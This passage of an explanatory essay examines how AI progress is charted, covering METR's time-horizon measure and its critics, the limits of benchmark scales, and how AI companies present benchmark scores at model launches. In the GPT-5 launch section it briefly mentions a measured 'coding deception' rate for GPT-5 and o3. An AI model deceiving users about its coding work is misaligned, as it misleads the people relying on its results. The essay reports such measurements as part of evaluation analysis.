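Marcus could not have known their scores in May, and outsiders still can't check them properly. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also cautions that the index covers easily verified tasks and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison.

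### From 50 per cent to 80

Sceptics most often criticise METR's chart over reliability. In *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, Kirgis (2026) always switches the chart to its 80 per cent setting because he considers a 50 per cent chance of success on a six-hour task "essentially useless". According to Naam, Mythos manages about three hours at 80 per cent, compared with the 16 or more hours at 50 per cent that caused the panic. Marcus adds, correctly, that a task set nearly exhausted at 50 per cent reliability can still have plenty of hard tasks left at 80 per cent.

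On METR's data, however, the stricter standard lowers the line without flattening it, and Marcus himself says the 80 per cent version has the same general shape. If 80 per cent horizons are five times shorter and horizons double every four months, models reach any given task length at 80 per cent success about nine months after they reach it at 50 per cent. That delay matters to an employer deciding what to automate this quarter but makes little difference to a forecast for 2030.

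Naam's more serious evidence comes from inside OpenAI, which reported in September 2026 how often its agents finished researchers' tasks without human help, grouping the tasks by how long a person would need. On tasks of under 15 minutes, agents succeeded 86 per cent of the time. The task length at which they reached 80 per cent was roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of the year, and July's figure was similar. Using Epoch's rule of thumb, Naam would expect OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to reach about four hours, 16 times as long.

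He admits the comparison is not like-for-like. Unlike METR's tasks, a researcher's request may depend on a week of conversations the agent never saw. Even a brief human correction also makes a nearly finished job count as a failure to work alone. And the four-hour figure is converted from index points. METR's three-hour figure for Mythos would be a safer comparison, and it still leaves a twelvefold gap. This strongly supports the view that benchmark horizons overstate what agents do unaided in real research.

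The data give weaker support to the idea that the horizon stood still. Naam compares July with a seven-month average that includes July. Even if the horizon had doubled every four months, July's figure would have been only about 1.6 times that average, or 24 minutes against 15. If OpenAI pooled all the tasks, the busy later months would count for more in the average and shrink the difference further. The September report already contained some evidence of improvement. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* notes that agents were succeeding more often on longer tasks than at the start of the year.

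On 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) added success rates for two groups of longer tasks, shown in the first two rows below. The other rows are rough estimates made by passing the type of curve METR uses through each month's two percentages, treating the tasks in the two groups as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
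| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80 per cent horizon hardly changed. A campaigner and a sceptic could each draw an honest chart from the same four percentages and reach opposite conclusions. The 80 per cent estimate is much less reliable, because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the table, and changing one input by one percentage point can shift it by several minutes. But it is close to the 15 minutes Naam took from OpenAI's earlier data.

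If the pattern is real, agents are getting much better at long research tasks while still failing on a persistent share of short ones, which makes the reliability objection stronger here than on METR's chart. The kind of work may matter more than its length. Agents succeeded alone on 79 per cent of requests to monitor a training run, but only 25 per cent of requests to write code for the systems that serve models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. That could bias the trend in either direction, because people who learn what agents do well will give them more of it, but people who come to trust them may also give them harder jobs.

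Other sceptics point to AI's limited effect on daily life so far. *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, published on the economics blog Noahpinion in July 2026, accepts that AI is improving rapidly in every kind of thinking but observes that people still drive to work, keep their jobs and live much as before. This is a good reason not to treat a capability chart as a forecast of economic change. It doesn't show whether capability growth is slowing, because new technology can take years to change how firms work.

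### What each gain costs

A curve can keep rising because people spend more and more to raise it. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that this is happening in AI. According to Noahpinion's summary of their argument in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), progress has accelerated, but each unit of it has cost more research money than the last. Naam also argues that diminishing returns will demand exponentially more computing power and money, and the philosopher Toby Ord has raised the problem of cost.

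OpenAI's figures show how quickly such bills can grow. At list prices, its median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, while the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. These totals don't show whether the cost per successful task rose, because researchers were also running many more agents at once.

Rising cost is the sceptics' best reason to expect the curve to flatten eventually, since no company's budget can keep growing tenfold. Marcus calls ignoring such limits the "trillion pound baby fallacy", after the mistake of expecting a baby that doubles its weight in four months to keep doing so until college. Some critics go further and fit an S-curve to METR's points. But the baby analogy shows only that growth will stop eventually, and most of the campaigners' forecasts need it to continue for just another year or two. METR saw no evidence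 at Anthropic of a serious obstacle in computing power, data or algorithms over the next 12 months, though it said it wasn't confident in that finding because it had changed its mind several times during the investigation.

### The forecasting record

People who expect a steep curve reply that forecasters keep underestimating progress. Benchmark designers have made the same mistake. Globaia charts the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rising from under 2 per cent to 52 per cent, and describes such problems as designed to resist progress for years. A designer's hope that a benchmark will last is a less precise prediction than a dated forecast, but dated forecasts have also been wrong.

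Even forecasters who worry about fast progress have underestimated it. TheZvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Globaia reports that in August even the most bullish author at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, put the chance of such a fast pace below 4 per cent. Naam acknowledges these errors and says he "could well be next".

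These misses are strong evidence against the prediction that scores will soon level off. But they matter much less to the argument about real work, because FrontierMath and Anthropic's index both rely on well-defined, checkable problems, and sceptics already concede rapid progress on those.

### Selection on the sceptics' side

Sceptics' charts involve the same choices as the charts they criticise. Marcus faulted OpenAI for showing two recent models without their history, yet his own conclusion in 2024 depended on a single short step at the end of each line. Naam concentrated on the 80 per cent horizon, although the same OpenAI report described improvement on longer tasks. He argues that an AI doing research alone would have to complete a great many steps reliably. That reason doesn't depend on the result, so his choice is defensible, but a reader who sees only his chart will miss the improvement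 on longer tasks.

A test can also be too hard to show progress. The forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* remarks that a chart of the GPT models on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the puzzles mentioned above, would be mostly a flat line. The post uses this to argue, correctly, that the choice of tasks decides what a chart seems to show. But near zero, as near the ceiling, large gains in the odds of success barely change the score. A model whose odds grow 2.7-fold with each step goes from 0.1 per cent to 0.3, 0.7 and 1.9, and on an axis that runs to 100 those four scores look like no progress.

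## The critics' case that benchmark curves cannot show speed

The shape of a progress curve depends heavily on the test when scores are near zero or near the ceiling. A third group of critics thinks this is true at almost every score. They accept that a benchmark can usually show which of two models is better, but deny that most charts of scores can show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

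### Why a point has no fixed size

A typical benchmark score is the share of a varied set of tasks that a model solves, and the designers decide how many tasks of each difficulty to include. A model gains many points at once when it reaches a level of difficulty that many of the tasks share, but the same amount of improvement adds almost nothing where there are few tasks. The slope of the curve therefore depends on both the improvement in the models and the designers' choice of tasks.

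Suppose two tests have 100 tasks each, sorted into the same six levels of difficulty. A company releases five models, six months apart. The first solves every task at level one and none above it, and each later model solves every task at exactly one more level.

| Model | Newly solved tasks, Test A | Score, Test A | Newly solved tasks, Test B | Score, Test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 35 | 35 |
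| Second | 10 | 20 | 35 | 70 |
| Third | 50 | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| Fourth | 10 | 80 | 5 | 80 |
| Fifth | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 |

The third model looks like a breakthrough on Test A, where the score jumps 50 points, but like the start of a plateau on Test B. Yet both tests rank the five models in the same order and give the last one the same score. The plateau on Test B starts at 70 per cent, so it would mislead even a reader who knows to distrust curves near 100.

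The example is easier than real cases because the six levels are equally far apart by assumption. For real tasks, nobody knows the distances, so nobody can correct for them. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts this with temperature, where one more degree Celsius is always the same amount hotter. Saying that AI is improving exponentially, that it is hitting a wall, or that one model was a big leap requires such a scale, and he argues that AI capability has none.

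For example, FrontierMath's main set had 300 problems, so a 20-point rise means that a new model solved 60 more. The model may be much better at mathematics generally, or it may have learned one technique that solves 60 fairly similar problems. The curve doesn't show which explanation is right. Finding out requires looking at which problems the model solved.

Adding more benchmarks is only a limited remedy. Researchers want tests that separate the models they have, so they tend to write tasks of similar difficulty, and many benchmark curves can then bend at the same time for the same artificial reason. A composite index may preserve this distortion instead of cancelling it. This matters for METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled, which depends on a point on an index representing as much ability in 2026 as in 2024. Infobae gives METR's overall range as 1.3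 to 3 times, which is suitably wide.

Even a real bend in a benchmark curve doesn't show what caused it. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) suspect that the more interesting question is whether the recent acceleration is a different kind of progress or only the result of bigger budgets, and they don't think benchmark curves can answer it.

Defenders of ordinary scores reasonably reply that people already judge one another by the share of questions they answer correctly, and that exams sort candidates into jobs passably well. But an exam mostly has to rank candidates, and the critics agree that benchmarks can rank models. Defenders also argue that a line that has stayed straight for years will probably stay straight a while longer, even if its units are odd. This argument is more persuasive for a measure with no maximum than for a fixed set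 of 100 tasks, where the next stretch of the line depends on which hard tasks the designers happened to include.

### The exception for time horizons

Lewis's objection applies to every existing measure of AI capability. Other critics exempt measures with natural units, which mean something outside the test. Their examples include the money an agent earns, how much faster people work with AI help, and METR's time horizons.

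Tests A and B show why time horizons are exempt. Suppose people had timed every task, and tasks at each level took twice as long as those at the level below. Both tests would show a horizon that doubled every six months, because adding more tasks of one length makes the estimate more precise around that length but doesn't by itself move the point at which a model succeeds half the time. Time horizons are also more useful for forecasting. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains that nobody can forecast benchmark scores for the AI of 2035, because nobody has built tests hard enough to challenge it. A horizon puts results from easy and hard tests on one scale, which forecasters can extend.

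The time that tasks take human experts can be used to measure the speed of AI progress only if two conditions hold. The human times must be right, or at least wrong by the same factor throughout, and each doubling of human time must add about the same difficulty for AI. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported that the time experts need strongly predicts whether a model succeeds. That is encouraging, but a relationship that is strong over the whole range can still depart from a straight line in places.

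### Whose time METR measured

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes that the chart "cannot be saved". He first objects that a computer scores the tasks, that they involve no other people or agents, and that few of them penalise a single mistake. METR rated its own tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, and in its original study no model succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half. Witkin thinks METR should have led with that result.

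A low success rate would have made a more sobering headline, but a rate measured at one date doesn't show how fast it is rising. The same is true of the tasks requiring judgement that METR added in November 2026, which will need several rounds of results to show a trend. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised.

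Memorised answers could distort the slope of METR's curve as well as its level. Most of METR's original tasks longer than a minute came from a collection called HCAST. Witkin identified 35 of the task families METR drew from it. Eleven had public solutions, and the tasks themselves were public in another ten. If newer models have absorbed more of this material than older ones, part of the rise in time horizons comes from recall.

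Witkin mainly criticizes the human timings. METR used 286 successful attempts for 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task, and recruited participants mainly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses for success and speed. Only the fastest person on a task earned the speed bonus, so Witkin argues that most participants still made more money by working slowly. Participants also lacked context. When METR compared some of them with its own engineers on problems from METR's code, the engineers, who maintained that code, were 5 to 18 times faster.

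Many readers answered that if all the timings are too long by the same factor, the line moves down but keeps its slope. Witkin replies that the error probably grows with task length, because an expert can save only seconds on a trivial task but hours on a long one. He is right that this would flatten the curve, and METR's numbers allow a rough estimate of how much. Its January figures of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5 imply a doubling every 151 days. The assumption within METR's range that most favors Witkin is that experts would be 5 times faster on the tasks GPT-4 could manage and 18 times faster on those Claude Opus 4.5 could. The horizons would then drop to 42 seconds and 18 minutes, and the doubling time would lengthen to about 211 days, which is a serious correction but still exponential growth.

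Correcting another fault that Witkin cites would make the curve steeper instead. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Removing that overhead would shorten short tasks by a larger proportion than long ones, so it would lower the early horizons most. Nobody has measured the net effect. METR's published intervals don't include it, because METR resamples its tasks but holds the human times fixed.

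### METR's own list

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, published a list of its limitations for METR. Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A job's price ought to reflect the hours involved, but on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between price and whether models succeeded, and Kwa wrote that he still didn't know why.

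He also warned about the 80 per cent horizons that sceptics prefer. METR draws each model's success curve from only two numbers, so the 80 per cent figure is not an independent measurement. Improvement on very hard tasks can tilt the curve and lower a model's 80 per cent horizon. Measuring a 99 per cent horizon, which an employer might need for critical work, would take roughly 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths.

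Kwa still defends the long-run slope of one doubling every six or seven months. He argues that the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so even an error that grows with length would hardly change the slope. His argument holds for the uneven error assumed above, 5-fold at one end and 18-fold at the other. That error lengthens the doubling time between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 by about 40 per cent, but would lengthen it by only about 16 per cent if spread over the full range of tasks.

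The same reasoning makes claims about recent acceleration fragile, since they depend on short windows. Kwa reports his colleague Tom Cunningham's point that most of the longer tasks have only estimated human times, so METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 113 days. If METR had overestimated the length of five-hour tasks by a factor of two, but not one-hour tasks, the doubling time would be 193 days and 2025 would look like an ordinary year. An error of that size is plausible, since ErnestScribbler's reworking of the timings allowed for a slightly larger one in a single model's horizon.

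METR's staff have said much the same to journalists. Sydney Von Arx told Grace Huckins, for a February 2026 article in *MIT Technology Review*, that people read too much into the graph in "a bunch of ways", a remark Thompson also quotes. Two months later, after Claude Opus 4.6 had scored well above the trend line, Lee quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could yet tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

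### Where longer tasks are no harder

Witkin and Kwa both discuss whether the human times are right. Nguyen and Fithian accept the times and ask whether difficulty rises evenly with them. METR's formula assumes that it does, so that every doubling of a task's length lowers a model's odds of success by the same factor. Nguyen and Fithian let the data decide. Using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they fitted

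log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

where t is the human time, α is the ability of the particular model, and β is a constant shared by all models. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. If f is a straight line, this is a version of METR's own method. Nguyen and Fithian used a monotone spline instead, a flexible curve that can steepen or level off but never fall. In a more elaborate version they also gave each task its own difficulty, since two half-hour tasks can be very different, and allowed for related tasks being hard or easy together.

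A flexible curve always fits the data used to fit it better than a straight line does, so they tested it on tasks left out of the fitting. They split the task families into five groups, fitted the curve on four and predicted results on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been predicted once. Both versions of the curve scored better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. The advantage came mainly from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual models it was too small to distinguish from chance.

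The fitted curve is close to straight except in the easy range between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. METR's recordings may explain part of the flatness because they include reading time, which makes a short task longer without making it harder for a machine. Nguyen and Fithian don't propose that explanation.

The flat stretch brings back the problem that human time was supposed to remove. Suppose, for illustration, that going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes three times as much extra ability as going from 3 minutes to 30, and that ability grows at a constant rate. If the first tenfold rise takes six months, the second takes 18. On a logarithmic chart, progress would appear to slow sharply halfway up, as it did on Test B.

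In METR's actual data, some models in the affected range get new horizons outside METR's 95 per cent intervals, but the estimates for the strongest models hardly move. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential rise that METR observed. When they plotted the models' abilities (the α values) without converting them back into minutes, and rescaled them, the points almost coincided with METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match. The steady climb on METR's chart is therefore a good picture of rising ability on these tasks, in the sense that equal steps up multiply the odds of success by equal amounts, but the labels in minutes become doubtful in the flat stretch.

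That partly provides the even scale Lewis says is missing, but only for this set of tasks and only if one accepts odds of success as the natural unit. It doesn't answer Witkin, because Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks are representative and the times well measured, while noting that 29 per cent of the tasks have an expert's value in place of valid timings. They also see no reason why tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours should follow the same line. Another flat stretch beyond that length would turn a small gain in ability into a very large jump in horizons, while a steep one would make progress appear to stall. The much longer tasks in METR's November update make this a practical question. Kinniment and colleagues include appendices on estimating difficulty and checking the time horizon.

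### What a crooked ruler can still forecast

Several readers of Witkin's essay thought his argument went too far. One objected that the graph plainly contains some signal, so people should learn something from it, and asked critics to write down exactly where they expect it to fail. This position is better than Witkin's claim that there is "far too much noise" for any genuine signal, because models that METR ranks higher do succeed on longer tasks, and extending the line has so far predicted results better than expecting it to level off.

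That success, though, came from using the chart to predict its own later points, and forecasting events in the world requires more from it. Kwa gives the example of the AI Futures Project's timelines model, which includes a number for how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes. Changing that number alone can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. The existing data establish the average slope fairly well but provide little evidence about whether doublings are getting easier or harder, so METR's chart is decent evidence for rapid progress over several years but poor evidence for a particular date.

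Better timings could cheaply settle part of the dispute. METR or a rival could give a random sample of METR's short and long tasks to salaried engineers who know the relevant code. If the engineers beat the original times by about the same factor at every length, the slope would not change and Witkin's main objection would fail. If they are far faster only on the long tasks, the estimated doubling time would have to rise. The best test for acceleration would be two sets of tasks, built by separate groups and fixed before the next models exist. If both showed a bend at the same date, it would be hard to attribute the bend to either group's choice of tasks.

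Whether the curve describes real work is a separate question, and evidence on it has started to come from inside the companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that estimates based on METR's chart, at 80 per cent success, are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's, and that the gap is growing. The gap is large enough to remain even if his figures contain considerable error, but its growth is less certain. Naam again converts points on the Epoch index into hours, which only works if a point always represents the same multiple of time. OpenAI's success rates are also measured on a mixed set of tasks that its researchers choose anew every day.

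Randomised trials would avoid both problems. Researchers could assign the same kinds of jobs to people with and without the latest AI, time them, and repeat the exercise every six months. This would measure hours saved, and a change in how fast that figure grew would matter to employers as well as forecasters. Such trials are slow and expensive, but people's opinions of their own speed-up can't replace them. Infobae reports that Anthropic's staff, in informal polls, estimated a speed-up of as much as 12 times, which METR dismissed as very weak evidence.

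Companies may already hold better evidence than anyone has published, including the material Anthropic cut from METR's report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra asking for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". But publication alone might not end the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the cut material had several plausible interpretations, and the METR and Anthropic researchers who saw it remain very unsure what it means.

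## What AI companies show when they launch a model

Much of what the public learns about a new AI model comes from the company's launch-day post, which has a table and a few charts. Unlike METR's chart, this post is the company's attempt to show that its model beats the others on sale. It shows progress over time mostly by comparing the model with the company's previous one.

There is a good case for this format, because a launch post compares products and a buyer choosing between two of them has little use for a history of AI. A saturated test doesn't help that buyer choose, so a company can fairly leave it out. Companies usually publish the details in the post or alongside it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) gives the number of tasks behind its coding score and warns readers not to compare mathematics results obtained with tools to results obtained without them. It also says that OpenAI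 ran every model at high reasoning effort, the most that a user might get. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a long technical report on the model's tests and risks, has the same date as the launch.

*Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, a July 2024 essay by the AI safety researcher Chan, answers "Of course not" but says that companies' specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct. Chan also doubts that exaggeration is always deliberate. OpenAI often updated its models without publishing new scores, and outsiders can't test a version once a company withdraws it. He objects to the headlines, which imply more than the specific claims support. Every number in a launch chart can therefore be accurate even if the ranking would not hold when the models are tested under equal conditions.

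### Bars that do not match their labels

OpenAI's livestream launching GPT-5 in August 2025 included a bar chart of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. GPT-5's bars were labelled 74.9 per cent with extended reasoning and 52.8 per cent without it, while the older o3's was labelled 69.1 per cent and GPT-4o's 30.8 per cent. FlowingData, a website about statistical graphics, pointed out that o3's bar was the same height as GPT-4o's and shorter than the 52.8 per cent bar for GPT-5.

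A second chart had correct bars but a wrong label. It gave GPT-5 a "coding deception" rate of 50 per cent and o3 a rate of 47.4 per cent, yet o3's bar was about three times as tall. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that OpenAI later changed GPT-5's figure to 16.5 per cent, which fits the bars, and redrew the separate coding chart to scale. The original video stayed online.

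Both were almost certainly errors. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blaming people who "were working late and were very tired". The deception chart is better evidence than his word, because its mistake made GPT-5 look about three times as deceptive as OpenAI had measured, and nobody trying to flatter the model would have chosen that.

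With the chart corrected, GPT-5 with reasoning still leads o3, but by 5.8 points, much less than the original bars showed. Without reasoning, GPT-5 trails o3 by more than 16 points, although the original bars showed it ahead.

A narrower dispute followed over how GPT-5 compared with a rival model. GPT-5 scored 74.9 per cent on the benchmark, just above the 74.5 per cent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, but OpenAI had run only 477 of the 500 tasks. PC Gamer reports that some observers, including Elon Musk, wondered whether OpenAI had dropped the other 23 because they would have lowered its score. OpenAI disclosed the omission and said it had used the tasks it had validated on its own systems, a criterion that doesn't depend on the scores.

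The omission could still have decided the order. GPT-5's score of 74.9 per cent on 477 tasks means it solved about 357. Its score on the full set would have been about 71 per cent if it had failed all 23 missing tasks, and 76 per cent if it had solved them all. It needed to solve about 16 of them to stay ahead of Claude. Chance matters even more, since the standard error of a score near 75 per cent on a set this size is about two points, five times the gap. *The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis* (2025), by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, mentions a complaint about missing error bars alongside the GPT-5 chart. Error bars would have shown that the two companies' models were statistically tied.

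### Highlights, cut axes and a replaced chart

Most launch graphics avoid this kind of mistake, and their effect comes from which true numbers the company puts first. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, opens with the claim that the model comes close to the intelligence of Claude Fable 5, the company's more expensive model, at half the price. Anthropic then charts performance at each effort setting so customers can compare results with cost. In its charts, Opus 5 comes within 0.5 per cent of Fable's best score on CursorBench, a coding test, at half the cost per task. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, it beats Fable's best result at just over a third of the cost.

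A company selling the cheaper of two good models has an obvious reason to draw charts that way, but buyers have an equally good reason to want them. Anthropic also disclosed less flattering facts. In the launch post, it concedes that Opus 5 remains behind its Mythos 5 on cybersecurity, and in its *System Card* (2026) it writes that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5. Whether the ranking holds up depends on whether a reader took it to mean "best value among our models" or "best model". *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports an independent index that gives Opus 5 61 points, Fable 5 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 59. It also reports that Opus 5 costs more per task than most models, which is compatible with costing half as much as Fable.

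Cutting the axis on a bar chart of those three scores exaggerates the differences between them. If the axis starts at zero, Opus 5's bar is about 3 per cent taller than Sol's. If it starts at 58, the bars are three, two and one units high, and Opus 5 appears to have three times Sol's ability. Both charts label the scores correctly and show the models in the same order. Only the apparent size of the lead changes, but that is often what people are arguing about when scores are close. The distortion occurs because a bar's length represents its value. On a chart of points, such as score against cost, a cut axis may be the only way to separate the models.

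Anthropic has also replaced a launch chart after publication. Schmalbach's *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad* describes a graph of score against cost on BrowseComp, which tests web research. In the first version, Claude Sonnet 5 lagged behind the more expensive Opus 4.8. The replacement extended the cost axis and showed a Sonnet curve that seemed likely to reach Opus's level if a customer spent enough. Anthropic noted the change in its post and explained that the original chart had underestimated Sonnet 5 because it used a simpler method than the company's standard one.

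The explanation is plausible, and a logged correction is much better than a silent one. But a company that looks for faults in its method when a chart is disappointing may publish a pleasing chart without checking it again. If that happens often, published charts will favour the company even though every correction is right.

### Unequal test conditions

Benchmark comparisons can be uneven, and one common reason is that the rival model is out of date. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, it compared the model with GPT-4 using scores that OpenAI had published a year earlier. Claude led on every test that Chan lists, though Anthropic disclosed in a footnote that other researchers had reported higher scores for GPT-4. OpenAI was by then selling GPT-4 Turbo, and Chan found that this version beat Claude on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. When using the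 models, however, Chan found Claude 3 slightly better.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o two months later, its chart compared models that had been prompted in different ways. OpenAI reported a score of 88.7 per cent for GPT-4o on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that Marcus charted. It had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step before answering, while the other models on the chart had answered without doing so. Under the same method as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2, which reduced its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. GPT-4o still led, but Chan considers differences of less than a point on such a test meaningless. The caption disclosed how OpenAI had prompted GPT-4o but did not make clear that the other models had been at a disadvantage.

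The best-known case of this kind is Google's launch of Gemini Ultra in December 2023. Google advertised 90.0 per cent on MMLU against 86.4 for GPT-4. To get Gemini's score, it sampled 32 chains of reasoning for each question and took the most common answer when enough of them agreed. GPT-4's score came from a single answer after five example questions. Google's technical report gave both models' results under both methods:

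| Method on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer after five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 chains of reasoning | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Gemini scores higher than GPT-4 under one method and lower under the other. Google disclosed in small labels that the methods differed, and its full table is a good example of what a company should publish. But the headline compared Gemini's better score with GPT-4's worse one.

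In February 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI drew a similar complaint over Grok 3. Its chart of scores on AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition, included results in which Grok answered each question 64 times and submitted its most frequent answer. OpenAI employees objected that the chart omitted the equivalent score for their company's rival model, o3-mini. The omission matters because taking the most frequent answer cancels out occasional mistakes. If a model answers a question correctly 60 per cent of the time, its most frequent answer over 64 attempts will be correct more than nine times in ten, even if all its wrong answers are the same.

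*TechCrunch* reported that on first attempts both Grok 3 reasoning models scored below o3-mini at its high setting, so the claimed lead depended on counting more than one attempt. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similar charts of its own models. That is a fair criticism of OpenAI, but a company comparing its own models can give all of them 64 attempts, and xAI gave them only to its own side. The comparison was unfair, although xAI did mark the extra attempts on the chart.

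### The best of several variants

A company can also gain an advantage before the published test, by trying several versions of a model and advertising the one that does best. The clearest case is Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta advertised a score of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick in second place, but it came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and that developers could not download. When LMArena ranked the version Meta had released, it came 32nd.

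Meta's small print mentioned an experimental chat version, which was partial disclosure at best, and LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer. A developer who chose Llama because of its rank would have got a different version from the one ranked. Llama's ranking fell sharply when it was corrected. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes a later admission by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

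*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, analysed about 2 million LMArena contests between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the results they liked, and that Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4.

If a company tests 27 equally good variants, and chance moves each one's measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above the true value. If some variants really are better, picking the best is ordinary product development, provided that the company releases the one it picked and measures it again with fresh votes. With Llama 4, Meta released a different variant from the one it had picked.

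The study also found that Google and OpenAI each received roughly a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with openly available weights shared about 30 per cent. Companies can use this data to train models that suit the site's visitors. LMArena disputed the findings and replied that it invites all providers to submit more models for testing. That invitation doesn't help much if only the largest companies can afford to build dozens of variants, and it doesn't address the results that are kept private. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the site, so they had an interest in the result.

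Branford and Kraft describe another undisclosed advantage. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it promoted the model's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid Epoch AI to create the benchmark, and the two had agreed to keep their partnership quiet until the launch. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Branford and Kraft argue that such behaviour undermines the idea of evaluation. The facts support a narrower criticism, because OpenAI's opportunity to train on the problems is not evidence that it did. But the companies withheld information about the funding when readers most needed it to decide how far to trust the score.

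### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

The largest gap between two honest scores for one model appeared on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's launch post for its new flagship, *GPT-6 Astra*, announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, published the same 99.9 per cent score and another of 62.7 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The two results come from different harnesses. Under the Standard harness, the model's only record is the notes it carries forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's system for managing long conversations, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses older material when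 the conversation grows too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for the second approach five weeks earlier. OpenAI's staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had helped solve open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8 per cent on simple games. They found that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, using a sixth of the output. OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT and its coding product Codex already work this way.

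This is a strong argument about what a customer will get. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to answer a different question, and its reason is equally sound. The harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn any skill a person can, should solve the games under those conditions. ARC Prize now reports and labels both kinds of result, and the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explain the difference.

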